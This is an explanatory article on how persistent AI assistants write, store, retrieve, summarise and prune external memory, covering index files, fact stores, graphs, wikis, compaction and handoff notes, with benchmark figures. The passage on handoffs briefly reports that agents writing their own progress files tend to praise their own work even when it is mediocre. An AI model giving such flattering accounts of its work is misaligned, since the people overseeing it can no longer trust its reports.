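# How persistent AI assistants store, retrieve, revise and prune their own memory

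## What it means for an assistant to have a memory

A persistent AI assistant is a program that runs on a large language model and works for the same person, or on the same project, over weeks or months. Some manage a calendar and correspondence, while others maintain software. Such an assistant needs a memory so that it can use in June what it learned in March. The language model does not provide one, because processing text does not change the model. The assistant therefore keeps notes in a memory store outside the model, which can be a set of files or a database. Whatever the assistant seems to remember from one day to the next is text that a program fetched from this store and added to the model's input.

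### A model that keeps nothing

Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and ordinary use does not change them. When a user sends a message, the software around the model combines standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text, which the model continues. The software assembles the whole text again for the next message, with the latest exchange added. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation with each request. The developer can make up the assistant's earlier replies, and the model will continue from them because it has no other record of what it wrote. Anthropic also offers a trial feature that stores a conversation on its own servers, but the stored conversation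 expires five minutes after the last request.

A session is one continuous run of the assistant. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, carries two kinds of text from one session to the next: instruction files that the user writes, and notes that the assistant writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. It loads both as ordinary text at the start of the session, and the model can fail to follow them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a hypothetical debugging assistant that has no such notes. Every Monday it works out the layout of the code again, rereads the same introductory file and retries the fix that broke the program on Friday.

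### Why a bigger window is not enough

The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in a request counts toward the limit: the instructions, every message, documents and images, tool descriptions, tool results, and the reply the model is writing. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for one of its leading models, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, or roughly 700,000 English words.

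With that much room, one could skip the notes and paste in the whole history every time. While the history is short enough, this often works better. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, tried both methods on conversations of about 100,000 tokens. With the full history in its window, GPT-5-mini answered 82% of the questions in one memory test correctly; the same model working from a store of extracted facts managed 49%. The extraction had squeezed each conversation down to about 2,900 tokens, and much of what the questions asked for went missing on the way. (A different model, GPT-OSS-120B, got only 48% even with the full history, so the advantage depends on a model that can make use of so long a text.)

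Cost favours the store. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compare the two over *N* questions:

$$C_{\text{history}}(N) = C_{\text{first}} + (N-1)\,C_{\text{cached}} \qquad C_{\text{store}}(N) = C_{\text{write}} + N\,C_{\text{read}}$$

Resending the history costs the full price the first time and about a tenth of that afterwards, because providers discount text they have processed recently. Even the discounted price grows with the length of the history. Filling the store costs about four cents per conversation, and each question then costs roughly a tenth of a cent. With a history of 100,000 tokens, the store became cheaper after about ten questions and had saved 26% by the twentieth. This assumes that the questions come close together. A user who comes back once a day would probably pay the full price each time, and on the same figures the store would be cheaper from the second question. The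 costs become significant with larger models. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for the whole request once it passes 272,000 tokens, so a single question on top of a 900,000-token history costs $18, or $1.80 if the provider still has the history in its cache.

Long contexts also slow the model down. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports timings of several open models on a small NVIDIA machine, and for some of them, later tokens took about twice as long as early ones.

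The same work reports that leading models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when frequent compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, kept their contexts short. The fact store, by contrast, lost 33 points. A likely reason for the difference is that a model in the middle of a task can predict fairly well what it will need next, whereas a memory test can cover any detail.

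A long text can also make the right passage harder to use. A model relates the tokens in its window to one another through attention, which gives each of them a share of a fixed total. The share that goes to the passage with the answer is

$$\frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0} + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

with *s*<sub>0</sub> for the score of that passage and *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub> for the scores of everything else. Each added token enlarges the denominator, but by how much depends on how closely it resembles what the model is looking for. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence that gave a secret code for "the river" in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. When random words or numbers surrounded it, four of the five models almost always found the code. When sentences of the same form took their place, the accuracy of one model fell to between 11% and 21%, and nearly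 all of the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code.

Nothing in Liu's texts marks one code as the right one, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. But a model that finds two undated addresses for the same user has to guess too. Liu's models were small and the task was artificial. In a more natural test, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and nearly all did worse on the longer ones. DeepSeek V3.1, the best model on the longer documents, dropped from 95% to 90%, and most models invented more answers.

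An assistant that works for long enough will exceed any context window. At 100,000 tokens each working day, which is not much for an assistant that reads documents and runs programs, it fills a million-token window in two weeks and generates about 13 million tokens in six months. Claude's interface returns an error when a request is too long, so a person or a program has to choose what to leave out.

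### Writing, managing and reading

Du describes the work of a memory as a cycle of writing, managing and reading, and puts it into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t) \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the model π chooses an action *a* based on the new input *x*, its current goals *g*, and whatever the reading operation R fetches from the store *M*. The operation U then updates the store using the input, the action, the result *o* and any signal of success *r*. Besides adding entries, U may summarise, merge duplicates, settle contradictions and delete. *Data Management for Agentic Memory*, by Li, Tian and Zhou, divides U into writing and managing. Writing extracts new entries from the conversation and from the agent's own actions. Managing runs as a separate process that goes over the entries already in the store.

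Most parts of a real system fit easily into this cycle. Writing includes saving a task's plan and progress before they drop out of the context window, and deciding which file or record they belong in. Managing includes supersession, which marks or replaces an old entry when a newer one takes its place; consolidation, which merges and generalises entries, often between sessions; and pruning, which removes entries or hides them from search. Provenance, the record of who or what an entry came from and when, must be captured at the time of writing, though it is mostly useful later. For reading, many assistants load a short index file at the start of each session and search the rest of the store as needed. Fixed rules such as "delete after 90 days" can control all of this, or the model can choose when to call memory tools. Du also describes models that learn to use such tools through trial and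 reward.

Researchers use different names for memory operations. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists formation, evolution and retrieval. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has five operations because it lists consolidation and forgetting separately and adds evaluation and governance.

### From Lisbon to Oslo

Suppose an assistant has kept notes for six months on a user who lives in Lisbon and works for an architecture firm there. The notes include the user's address and employer, a dentist's name, a standing call on Mondays at nine, a preference for short emails, and a half-finished application for a parking permit. After the user rejected three drafts, the assistant also noted that proposals to clients should open with the price. Then, during a conversation about something else, the user mentions a new job in Oslo and a move at the end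 of the month.

The address is still right today but will soon be wrong. The dentist and the parking permit will soon be useless, although the user mentioned neither. If the Monday call continues after the job change, it will shift by an hour, because Oslo is an hour ahead of Lisbon. The user presumably still likes short emails. The advice about prices may have suited only the old firm's clients. It will always be true that the user once worked in Lisbon, and this will matter when a tax return is due. The user is unlikely to list these changes one by one.

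### What the store contains

An episode is a raw record of what happened, such as the transcript of the session in which the user announced the move. A fact is a single statement about the user or the world, such as that the user lives in Lisbon. A lesson is a general statement that a model draws from one or more episodes, like the advice about prices. Working state is the plan, progress and open problems that an agent needs to continue its current task. In this example, that means the permit application and the list of documents still missing.

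An assistant can derive one kind of entry from another. In Du's example, a user corrects the format of a date on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the assistant condenses these episodes into a preference for day before month. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole classification on this progression, from raw records of single tasks, to corrected versions of those records, to rules that sum up many tasks.

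Much of the literature takes its terms from psychology instead. Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, of events at a particular time and place, from semantic memory, of general knowledge that isn't tied to when it was learned. Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do something. CoALA, a framework for language agents, applied these terms to AI and also used "working memory" for whatever is in the context window. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes CoALA as a default reference for the field. Episodes and facts correspond fairly well to episodic and semantic memory. Lessons fall somewhere between semantic and procedural memory. Working state begins as working memory, but a saved copy outlasts the context window.

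Surveys do not apply the terms consistently. Du would classify the note that the user lives in Lisbon as semantic memory. Hu and colleagues would classify it as factual memory, a category that covers both episodic and semantic memory. Li and colleagues would probably classify it as personal memory, which they add as a fourth kind of long-term memory. Reflexion is a 2023 system in which a model writes a post-mortem after a failed task and reads it before the next attempt. Du classifies it as episodic memory, while Hu and colleagues classify it as experiential. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) excludes user profiles and conversation records unless they are closely tied to the model's architecture.

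Han and colleagues use the psychological terms only for design, and warn against concluding that these systems remember as people do. That seems about right. For someone running a memory store, it matters more that a fact can go out of date, that a lesson can be wrong from the start, and that working state loses most of its value when the task is done. Memory can also be stored in the model's weights, but nobody can easily find a user's birthday there, let alone correct or delete it. Du gives this as a reason most deployed agents keep their memory in an external store that people can inspect.

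### Finding an entry by its meaning

Many stores rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text's meaning, and a separate model computes it in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used 1,536 numbers for each fact. To compare two embeddings *u* and *v*, their software computed the cosine of the angle between them,

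$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. For every question the software fetched the 20 facts with the highest values. A question about where to send a parcel can thus turn up the user's address even if the two texts share no words.

But "the user lives in Lisbon" and "the user lives in Oslo" are also close in meaning, and their similarity doesn't show which is current. Luo and colleagues note that outdated knowledge often fails unnoticed because it still looks relevant to the question.

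### An assistant that writes its own sources

Software retrieved passages by similarity before agents had memories. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, searches encyclopedia articles, manuals or company documents and gives the model the passages that best match a question. Han and colleagues say that RAG is mainly concerned with finding text, long context windows with capacity, and memory with the whole life of an entry, including when to update it and how to delete it. Hu and colleagues add that the classic RAG collection is static and comes from outside the agent, whereas an agent's memory grows out of its own actions and their results. They concede that the boundary has blurred and that RAG and memory researchers both claim some of the same systems.

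An error in a manual stays the same until somebody corrects it, but an assistant writes its own notes, so one error can lead to others. A later session reads the wrong note as true, acts on it, and may write more notes that agree with it. Suppose that in the fourth month the user had spent a week in Oslo for interviews, and the assistant had recorded that the user had moved there. It would have started scheduling calls in Oslo time and suggesting Norwegian dentists, and the transcripts would have filled with mentions of Oslo. Anyone who then checked the store would have found a dozen entries in agreement, all of which came from one misreading.

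An error in memory can also keep an agent from seeing the evidence against it. Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that an online service always fails with a certain setting. The agent stops calling the service with that setting, so it never sees such a call succeed.

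## How the store is laid out: files, fact lists, linked notes and wikis

An assistant could keep the note about Lisbon as a line in a text file, a row in a database, a card linked to other cards, or a sentence on a longer page about the user. The layout affects how much the assistant sees at the start of a session and what goes wrong once there are thousands of notes.

### Files with an index

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the layout that Claude Code uses for the notes it writes itself. Each software project has a folder on the user's computer, with one file per memory and an index, MEMORY.md, that has one line per memory. The files are in Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings, lists and links). Claude Code loads the index at the start of every session, and the model opens the other files, called topic files, only when it needs them.

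Every memory has one of four types. If Claude Code kept the notes on the user in Lisbon, the preference for short emails would have the type "user". The advice about prices would be "feedback", which covers corrections and approaches that the user has confirmed. The parking permit would be "project", the type for ongoing work, deadlines and decisions, and a link to the city's list of required documents would be "reference". The file about the move might look like this:

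```
---
type: user
modified: 2026-06-12T09:40:00Z
---
Lives in Lisbon until the end of June, then moves to Oslo for a new job.
```

Claude Code fills in the "modified" line itself, so that the note's age is visible in later sessions. But the date is when the note was last written, so a small change of wording makes an old fact look recent.

The index has a size limit. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or the first 25KB, whichever comes first, so if the lines average *b* bytes, the number that fit is

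$$n = \min\left(200,\ \frac{25{,}600}{b}\right)$$

At 150 bytes a line, or some 25 words, the index reaches its byte limit after about 170 lines. An assistant that saves two memories each working day would reach that limit in four months. Any lines after that are missing from the next session. If the assistant adds new lines at the bottom, it loses the newest ones, so it would still see the old line about Lisbon but not the newer one about Oslo. The topic file about Oslo is still on the disk, and a search of the folder would find it. But the model has little reason to search, because it already has the Lisbon address.

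Claude Code measures the index after every write. When the index nears the limit, Claude Code reminds the model to keep one line per entry, move details into topic files, and merge or drop stale entries. If a write puts the index over the limit, Claude Code still saves it but returns an error telling the model to rewrite the index. This leaves the repair to the model, which has to interrupt another task to choose which of its 170 lines to remove.

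The 25KB limit is only about 6,000 tokens of English, which is small next to a window of a million. It is probably set this low because longer text causes problems even when it fits in the window. Anthropic also advises users to keep their hand-written instruction files under 200 lines, because the model follows longer ones less reliably.

The open-source assistant OpenClaw sorts its notes by how long they should last. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, USER.md contains the user's profile as current instructions without dates, such as "write short emails". MEMORY.md contains other lasting facts and decisions, and detailed notes go into a separate file for each day. A new session starts with the profile, the long-term file, and the notes from today and yesterday, and the assistant has to search for anything older. Another file, DREAMS.md, lets people review what background consolidation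 has done.

When a preference changes, the assistant is supposed to replace the line in the profile and keep the history in the daily notes. After a user moves from Lisbon to Oslo, "use Lisbon time" becomes "use Oslo time", and that day's note explains why. If the assistant only replaces the line, the store loses the record of the years in Lisbon, which the user may need later, for example for a tax return.

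OpenClaw also recommends that notes affecting later actions include the condition under which they apply, when they expire, and whose instruction they record, if that matters. For example, if the user says not to send the proposal until Thursday, the note should include "until Thursday".

MEMORY.md can outgrow its budget here too. OpenClaw keeps the whole file on disk but shortens the copy the model receives, and a user can run a command to compare the two sizes.

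An assistant can work with its memory as files even if the memory is stored in another form. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers who build their own assistants, describes six commands the model can use: view, create, replace text, insert, delete and rename. The developer's program carries them out, and may store the contents in folders or under keys in a database. In the recommended version, replacing text works only if the old text appears word for word and exactly once, which keeps a careless edit from changing the wrong line. An automatic instruction tells the model to look at its memory directory before doing anything else. The model gets back a list of file names and sizes, so a file with a vague name like "notes2" is easy to overlook.

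Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted version in which the store appears as a folder on the agent's machine, and the model manages it with ordinary shell commands. Several agents can share one store, some with read-only access. A log records which agent and session made each change, and developers can go back to an earlier version.

Other coding agents save different things. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of agents' source code, found that Cline and Gemini CLI save rules the model has written for itself, while OpenCode saves every message and tool result in a database so it can resume an interrupted session. Five of the agents it studied kept no memory between sessions.

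Files stay readable as they accumulate, but their contents may not stay correct. *Agent memory*, the Agentic AI Foundation's overview of these designs, describes how a memory file gradually collects current guidance, old decisions, debugging notes, duplicates and guesses. A reader can see all of these entries but may not know which to believe.

### Lists of facts

Mem0, an open-source memory system, reads conversations and extracts short statements from them. An entry is one sentence, its embedding, and a little information such as which user it belongs to. Entries have no links to one another, and the system finds them by the similarity of their embeddings. (Mem0 can also update or delete old facts when new ones arrive.)

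Du notes that stores with this layout can handle millions of records, but can only be searched by similarity, not by what caused what. The software usually fetches a fixed number of facts for each question, so as the store grows, more near-duplicates compete for those places. For example, twenty remarks about meetings in Lisbon can crowd out the only one about Oslo.

A sentence may also lose its meaning when it is stored without the conversation around it. *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) tested this with digital models of buildings. Each of 143 tasks came with about 28 earlier chat sessions, in which a user had mentioned details missing from the building model, such as a price or the type of window glass. A later question required both the chats and the building model. Mem0 returned facts on the right subject in 90% of the tasks, but returned everything the answer needed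 in only 49%. When the researchers told Mem0 to save exact quantities, units and names as self-contained facts, its scores fell slightly, mainly because the new rule broke each specification into smaller pieces.

### Notes with links

One remedy is to save more with each fact and connect it to others. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) bases this approach on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping notes on cards that refer to one another. Each note stores the original text and its time. A language model adds keywords, tags and a description of the context, and the software computes a single embedding from the text and these additions. The note also lists the notes it is linked to.

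When a new note comes in, the software finds the existing notes with the most similar embeddings, and the model chooses which of them to link to the new one. The model then checks whether the keywords, tags and descriptions of those similar notes need updating in light of the new note. Any rewritten note replaces the old version. If the new note is about the job in Oslo, the model might add to the description of the Monday call that the time will shift. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the published code needs two model calls for each memory it stores.

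Xu and colleagues measured what the links and the rewriting contribute. They tested on LoCoMo, a set of long invented conversations with questions about them, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their wording matched the correct ones. On questions that combine several sessions, GPT-4o-mini scored 45.9 with the full A-MEM system, 31.2 without the rewriting, and 24.6 with neither rewriting nor links. On questions with no answer in the conversation, however, the same model did better with the whole conversation in its context window (69.2) than with A-MEM (50.0).

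The model can miss useful links because it considers only notes that are already similar to the new one. For example, "has a new job in Oslo" may not be very similar to "parking permit: proof of address still missing". In a small store the permit note might make the list anyway, but with thousands of notes it probably won't. The model also rewrites descriptions that it generated itself, so a note with good text can end up with a misleading description, which then affects which searches find it.

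### Graphs with several kinds of link

Most people would say that the new job is the reason to drop the parking permit, which is a different relation from similarity. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA*, keep such relations apart. An entry in their system is an event with its text, its time, an embedding and some attributes, such as the people and places involved. Four separate sets of links connect the events:

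- Temporal links put the events in order.
- Semantic links connect events whose embeddings have a cosine above a set threshold.
- Entity links tie each event to the people, places or things it involves, so that everything about Oslo meets at one point.
- Causal links run from one event to another that a language model thinks it led to.

The software adds an event in two stages. While the user waits, it only stores the text, computes the embedding, and attaches the event to the end of the timeline, without calling a language model. Later, a background process collects everything within two links of the new event and asks a model for causal and entity links. The software can then follow the causal links to answer "why" questions and the timeline to answer "when" questions.

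On LoCoMo, again with GPT-4o-mini and with another model as judge, MAGMA scored 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for A-MEM and 0.48 for giving the model the full conversation. MAGMA's score dropped to 0.644 without causal links, 0.647 without the timeline, and 0.666 without entity links. It dropped the most, to 0.637, when the software no longer chose links to suit the question, so the links help less without a good way to choose among them.

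Much of MAGMA's lead comes from questions that the conversation doesn't answer, where it scored 0.74 and Nemori, the runner-up at 0.59 overall, scored 0.33. Nemori was level with MAGMA on questions about time, slightly behind on two other types, and ahead on questions that combine several sessions. Recognizing unanswerable questions is valuable in an assistant, but one wouldn't expect it to be a causal graph's main strength. The conversations in LoCoMo also average only 9,000 tokens, so the test can't show how well such a graph works after a year of use. On LongMemEval, where the histories exceed 100,000 tokens, MAGMA's lead over using the full text was smaller, at 61% to 55%.

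As a graph grows, it contains more links that a model has guessed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong or missing links can lead to errors in later answers, and that several graphs take more storage and engineering than a flat list. Someone also has to make sure that "Oslo", "the Oslo office" and "the new place" lead to the right points. In the test with building models, Du and colleagues tried Graphiti, the software behind Zep, whose graph records when each relation was valid. Graphiti often found the right subject, but individual specifications were split across several points and links, and the agent did not retrieve them whole.

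### Wikis

The layouts described so far mostly store small entries that the assistant has to recombine for every question. In *LLM Wiki*, Karpathy (2026) proposes doing that work once, when new material arrives. The wiki's first layer is the sources (articles, transcripts, data files), which never change. The second is a folder of Markdown pages on people, concepts and topics. The model writes all of these pages and links them to one another. The third layer is a file of conventions, so that the model files material the same way in every session.

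When the user adds a source, the model reads it, writes a summary page, and revises the pages it affects, which can be 10 to 15. It notes where the new material contradicts the old. It also updates an index that has one line per page and adds an entry to a chronological log. In the running example, the model would revise the pages for the user, the old firm, the weekly calls and the permit after reading the transcript about Oslo, and the transcript would remain available for checking.

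Karpathy reports that the index is enough for about 100 sources and some hundreds of pages, after which the wiki needs a proper search engine. Checking for contradictions becomes laborious sooner, because *n* pages form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 125,000 for 500 pages and 28 million for 7,500. One user who commented on the proposal checks only the pages that have changed and those within one or two links of them. This can miss contradictions between unchanged pages, so the user also runs a full check after adding a lot of material.

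Another commenter worried that repeated rewriting would remove nuance or turn an invented detail into accepted truth. Keeping the sources helps people catch such errors only if each claim links to the passage it came from. OpenClaw's *Memory wiki* describes a plugin that gives each claim its own text, status, confidence and date, along with a list of evidence that can point to particular lines in a source. The plugin reports contradictions, stale pages and claims without evidence. It also reserves part of each page for people's own notes, which it leaves unchanged when it regenerates the rest. The wiki supplements OpenClaw's ordinary memory.

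*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) presents a similar design with stricter rules. The agent can arrange its topic pages freely, but a core file has a maximum size. Before an edit takes effect, a program checks that the sources are unchanged and that every link and reference points to something that exists. If the check fails, the old version stays. Such a program can catch a reference to a missing transcript, but it can't tell whether an existing transcript supports the claim that cites it.

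Designers disagree about what to do with an outdated claim. According to *Beyond Memory* (2026), one successor to Karpathy's proposal overwrites it, while the paper's own system leaves it in place.

### Files or a database

The main argument for files is that models already know how to use them. Coding agents routinely search, read and edit text files, and Anthropic says, based on internal tests, that its agents use memory best when it builds on tools they already have. One customer it quotes reports 97% fewer errors on the first attempt, but such figures compare an agent with memory to the same agent before it had memory, and don't show that a database would have done worse. Skill with files also isn't quite enough. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) stored records of past work as files for a coding agent to search, and warns that such an agent may look at too much or too little. The researchers gave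 the agent written instructions, an overview of the files and a small helper program.

People can also read files, correct them in any editor, and take them elsewhere. OpenClaw can import the Markdown notes of Claude Code and two other assistants, which would be much harder if each used its own database.

A database is better than a folder of notes at answering questions with several conditions, such as Du's example of finding all failures involving a certain service in the last seven days. With notes, the model would have to open every file that might qualify, and could easily miss one. But somebody has to decide in advance which fields and relations the database will have. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) keeps everything in one PostgreSQL database: events, graph links, the provenance of each entry, a keyword index, and embeddings of 3,072 numbers. At four bytes per number, the embedding of a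 150-byte fact takes up about 80 times as much space as the fact.

Many systems use both files and a database. OpenClaw builds a search index in SQLite, a small database, over its Markdown files. A user who commented on Karpathy's proposal does the same with about 7,500 notes on a fleet of servers. A keyword search takes 0.07 seconds with the index, compared with 0.5 to 1.2 seconds for reading through all the files. The notes are the authoritative copy, so if the index breaks, the user deletes it and builds a new one.

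Few experiments compare the layouts under equal conditions. In Du and colleagues' experiment, Mem0 did best, with 32% of answers correct, and Markdown files came second at 25%, a gap that could be due to chance. When a different model answered the questions from the same stores, the files scored higher than Mem0. Changing what went into the store had a larger effect than changing the layout or the answering model. When the software read only the user's messages and not the assistant's replies, the files rose from 25% to 54% and Mem0 from 32% to 52%. (The researchers had put all the important facts into the user's messages, so the effect would be weaker in real use.) The files scored 25% when each statement carried a reference to the original message, and 18% without the references. These tests used a single memory file that the agent received whole, so they provide little evidence about an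 index with hundreds of topic files.

An assistant can also leave its memory almost unorganised. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, had a program append every message and tool result to one long text file, which the model could search for words and patterns. A small model trained to work this way answered 95% to 97% of questions about exact details in long streams of records, while versions that relied on summaries or hid old results got at most 21%. Keeping everything avoids having to decide in advance which details will matter later. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from searches of raw chat logs, and recommends adding facts, links or pages only where a task needs faster answers or a higher level of abstraction. However, searching raw text repeatedly takes a lot of reading. In one test in *LMEB* (2026), an agent used about 80,000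 tokens to find the memories for a simple question and 209,000 for one that combined several.

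## Saving work before it leaves the context window

Even an assistant that saves every word to disk has to choose what stays in the context window. During a long task, the window fills up with material the assistant needed only once, such as web pages, test results, and files it opened to check a single line. Some of this has to be removed before the work can continue. Anything the assistant has not written down by then is lost, or at least hard to find again.

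### Paging between the window and the store

Many current methods go back to *MemGPT* (2023) by Packer, Wooders and colleagues. MemGPT adapts paging, the technique operating systems use to let programs use more memory than the computer has by moving data between fast memory and the disk. It treats the context window as the fast memory and two databases as the disk. One database, recall storage, automatically receives every message. The other, archival storage, contains only what the model saves there.

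MemGPT divides the window into fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. At the head of the queue is a summary of everything that has already dropped out of it. When the text reaches a warning level, for example 70% of the window, the software adds a message about the lack of space, and the model can copy important details into its notes or into archival storage. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages, for example half a window's worth, and generates a new summary from the old one and the removed messages:

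$$S_{k+1} = \text{summarise}(S_k,\ E_k)$$

Here *S*<sub>k</sub> is the current summary and *E*<sub>k</sub> is the batch. The version of GPT-4 that Packer and colleagues used had a window of 8,192 tokens. At their estimate of 50 tokens per message, each batch would contain about 80 messages. By the thousandth message, the summary of the first batch would have been rewritten about ten times. The original messages stay in recall storage, where the model can still search for them.

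Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about details from five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 92.5% correctly with MemGPT and 32.1% without it, when it received only a summary of the sessions. The sessions had about a dozen messages each and about 3,000 tokens in total, so the full text would have fit in the context window. The test therefore measured how much a summary loses, and GPT-4 might have done just as well by reading the full text. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 66.9% with the same memory functions, presumably because it used them less skilfully.

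According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), MemGPT later became Letta, a platform for building agents with memory. Newer systems still have the same basic risk. When software moves the wrong record out of the context window, no error message appears and the next reply is slightly worse. Du notes that finding such a mistake requires detailed logs of memory operations, which few systems keep.

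### Clearing and summarising

Anthropic advises developers to find the smallest set of useful tokens that lets the model do its job. Old tool results are the easiest thing to remove. A tool result is the output an agent gets when it runs a program, opens a file or searches the web. Once the agent has used a result, it rarely needs the full text again, and it can often repeat the call if it does.

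Claude's developer platform can automatically clear old tool results and keep the rest of the conversation, a feature Anthropic calls context editing. In one configuration from *Memory & context management with Claude Sonnet 4.6* (Notov, 2025), clearing starts at 35,000 input tokens and spares the five most recent tool uses. Another rule removes the model's reasoning from all but the latest turn. Developers can also set a minimum amount to clear, because clearing changes the earlier part of the request and the provider can't reuse its cached copy from that point on. Saving a few hundred tokens isn't worth losing the caching discount. In Notov's demonstration, the tool results were apparently too short to reach the minimum, so the platform cleared only old reasoning, which saved 166 tokens in a request of about 8,000.

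Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that, on an internal set of complex, multi-step search tasks, context editing alone improved performance by 29% over a baseline, and context editing combined with the memory tool improved it by 39%. Anthropic doesn't give the scores or describe the baseline, which was presumably the same agent without either feature. If both figures are relative gains, adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over context editing alone (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). Most of the benefit therefore came from removing text, though search tasks may not need many lasting notes. In a separate 100-turn web search test, context editing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of room.

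Clearing tool results does not help much when the conversation itself is long. Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes condensing older turns into one entry, saving it in the session transcript, and leaving recent messages intact. The Agentic AI Foundation calls the summary a lossy boundary. For the user's parking permit, a summary might keep the list of missing documents but drop a remark that the landlord can't sign anything before the 20th, and the assistant would then ask for the signature on the 12th.

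Nobody knows in advance which details will matter in later turns. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives this as a reason for keeping a complete log of the session outside the context window. The agent can fetch any part of the log, such as the events that led up to a particular action. Like MemGPT's recall storage, the log lets the model repair a bad summary, but only if the model suspects that something is missing. If the summary omits a topic entirely, the model has no reason to search for it, a problem Du calls memory blindness.

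### Handing over to a fresh session

Engineers at Anthropic noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. This behavior, which they called "context anxiety", could persist after compaction because the same agent continued with a shortened history. The engineers therefore cleared the window completely and gave a new agent a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. This worked better, but it took extra time and tokens, and the new agent depended on the note for anything that the project's files didn't show.

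For software projects, Anthropic used several files instead of one note. The user might ask for a copy of the chat program Slack. According to AI Engineer's account of the method, a first agent turns this request into a list of features, a progress file, a start script, and a Git repository, which records every change to the code. An entry in the feature list might look like this:

```
{"feature": "user can search old messages", "passes_tests": false}
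```

Anthropic's team chose JSON, a strict data format, for this list because its models were less likely to overwrite it. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* explains that each later session makes some progress on the project and leaves an update. The next session reads the progress file and the Git history to see what has been done.

These records are more useful together because they come from different sources. The agent writes the progress file itself, and Anthropic's engineers found that agents tend to praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The Git history shows what changed, and a test can show whether a feature works. If the progress file lists the search function as finished but its test fails, the agent should rely on the test result in the next session.

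With Claude Opus 4.5, the tendency to wrap up work early largely disappeared, so the engineers dropped the resets and ran the whole project as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Whether an agent should start afresh mid-task therefore depends on the model. A handoff note is still useful when a session ends for another reason, such as a crash or the end of the working day.

### What prompts a lasting note

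A handoff note is for one task, and it makes sense to write it when the session is about to end. It is less clear when to save facts that should last for months.

The simplest trigger for saving a fact is a user's request, such as "remember that I'm vegetarian". But users ask only when they think of it. The user who mentioned the move to Oslo was talking about something else and didn't ask the assistant to remember it.

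When a model has to judge for itself what is worth remembering, it must do so before it knows what comes next, as Anthropic's engineers point out in *The components of agent memory* (2026). 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of their experiments, describes how they tested this. Claude answered a series of questions about a database, each in a fresh session, and learned the correct answer after each one. It could carry information over to later questions only by writing it in a memory folder.

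Telling Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 about the folder was enough to clearly improve their results. When the engineers added a rule to record only failures, both models lost most of that gain, perhaps because successful queries are also useful later. The older Sonnet 4.6 needed more guidance. It often ignored its notes and didn't test its explanations for wrong answers. An instruction to use the notes and test the explanations nearly doubled its score. Anthropic now gives its leading models only a short instruction to save a note when someone asks or when something is clearly worth remembering.

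A busy model may still put off writing until the window is nearly full. OpenClaw therefore forces a decision shortly before compaction, in what it calls a memory flush. The timing depends on the size of the window *W*, a reserve *R* and a margin *m*. For a small window of 32,768 tokens, OpenClaw gives these values:

$$\text{flush from } W - R - m = 32{,}768 - 8{,}192 - 4{,}000 = 20{,}576$$

$$\text{compact from } W - R = 32{,}768 - 8{,}192 = 24{,}576$$

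The flush then works as follows:

1. OpenClaw tracks the length of the conversation, and estimates it if the model server doesn't report it.
2. When the length passes the flush threshold, OpenClaw makes a private copy of the conversation and adds an instruction to save important context now.
3. The model writes to the daily note. It can only add text at the end, and OpenClaw rejects a write that repeats whole paragraphs, so that the model can try again with only the new entries. A paraphrase of an old entry gets through.
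4. The model ends with a fixed code word, which OpenClaw does not show to the user. If nothing is worth saving, the code word is the whole reply.
5. The user's conversation continues without any trace of the flush. Compaction follows when the length passes the higher threshold.

OpenClaw flushes once per compaction cycle, and skips the flush if the agent isn't allowed to write to its workspace. If the flush is skipped or fails, OpenClaw still compacts the conversation into a summary, even though the agent has saved nothing, and the user may not notice.

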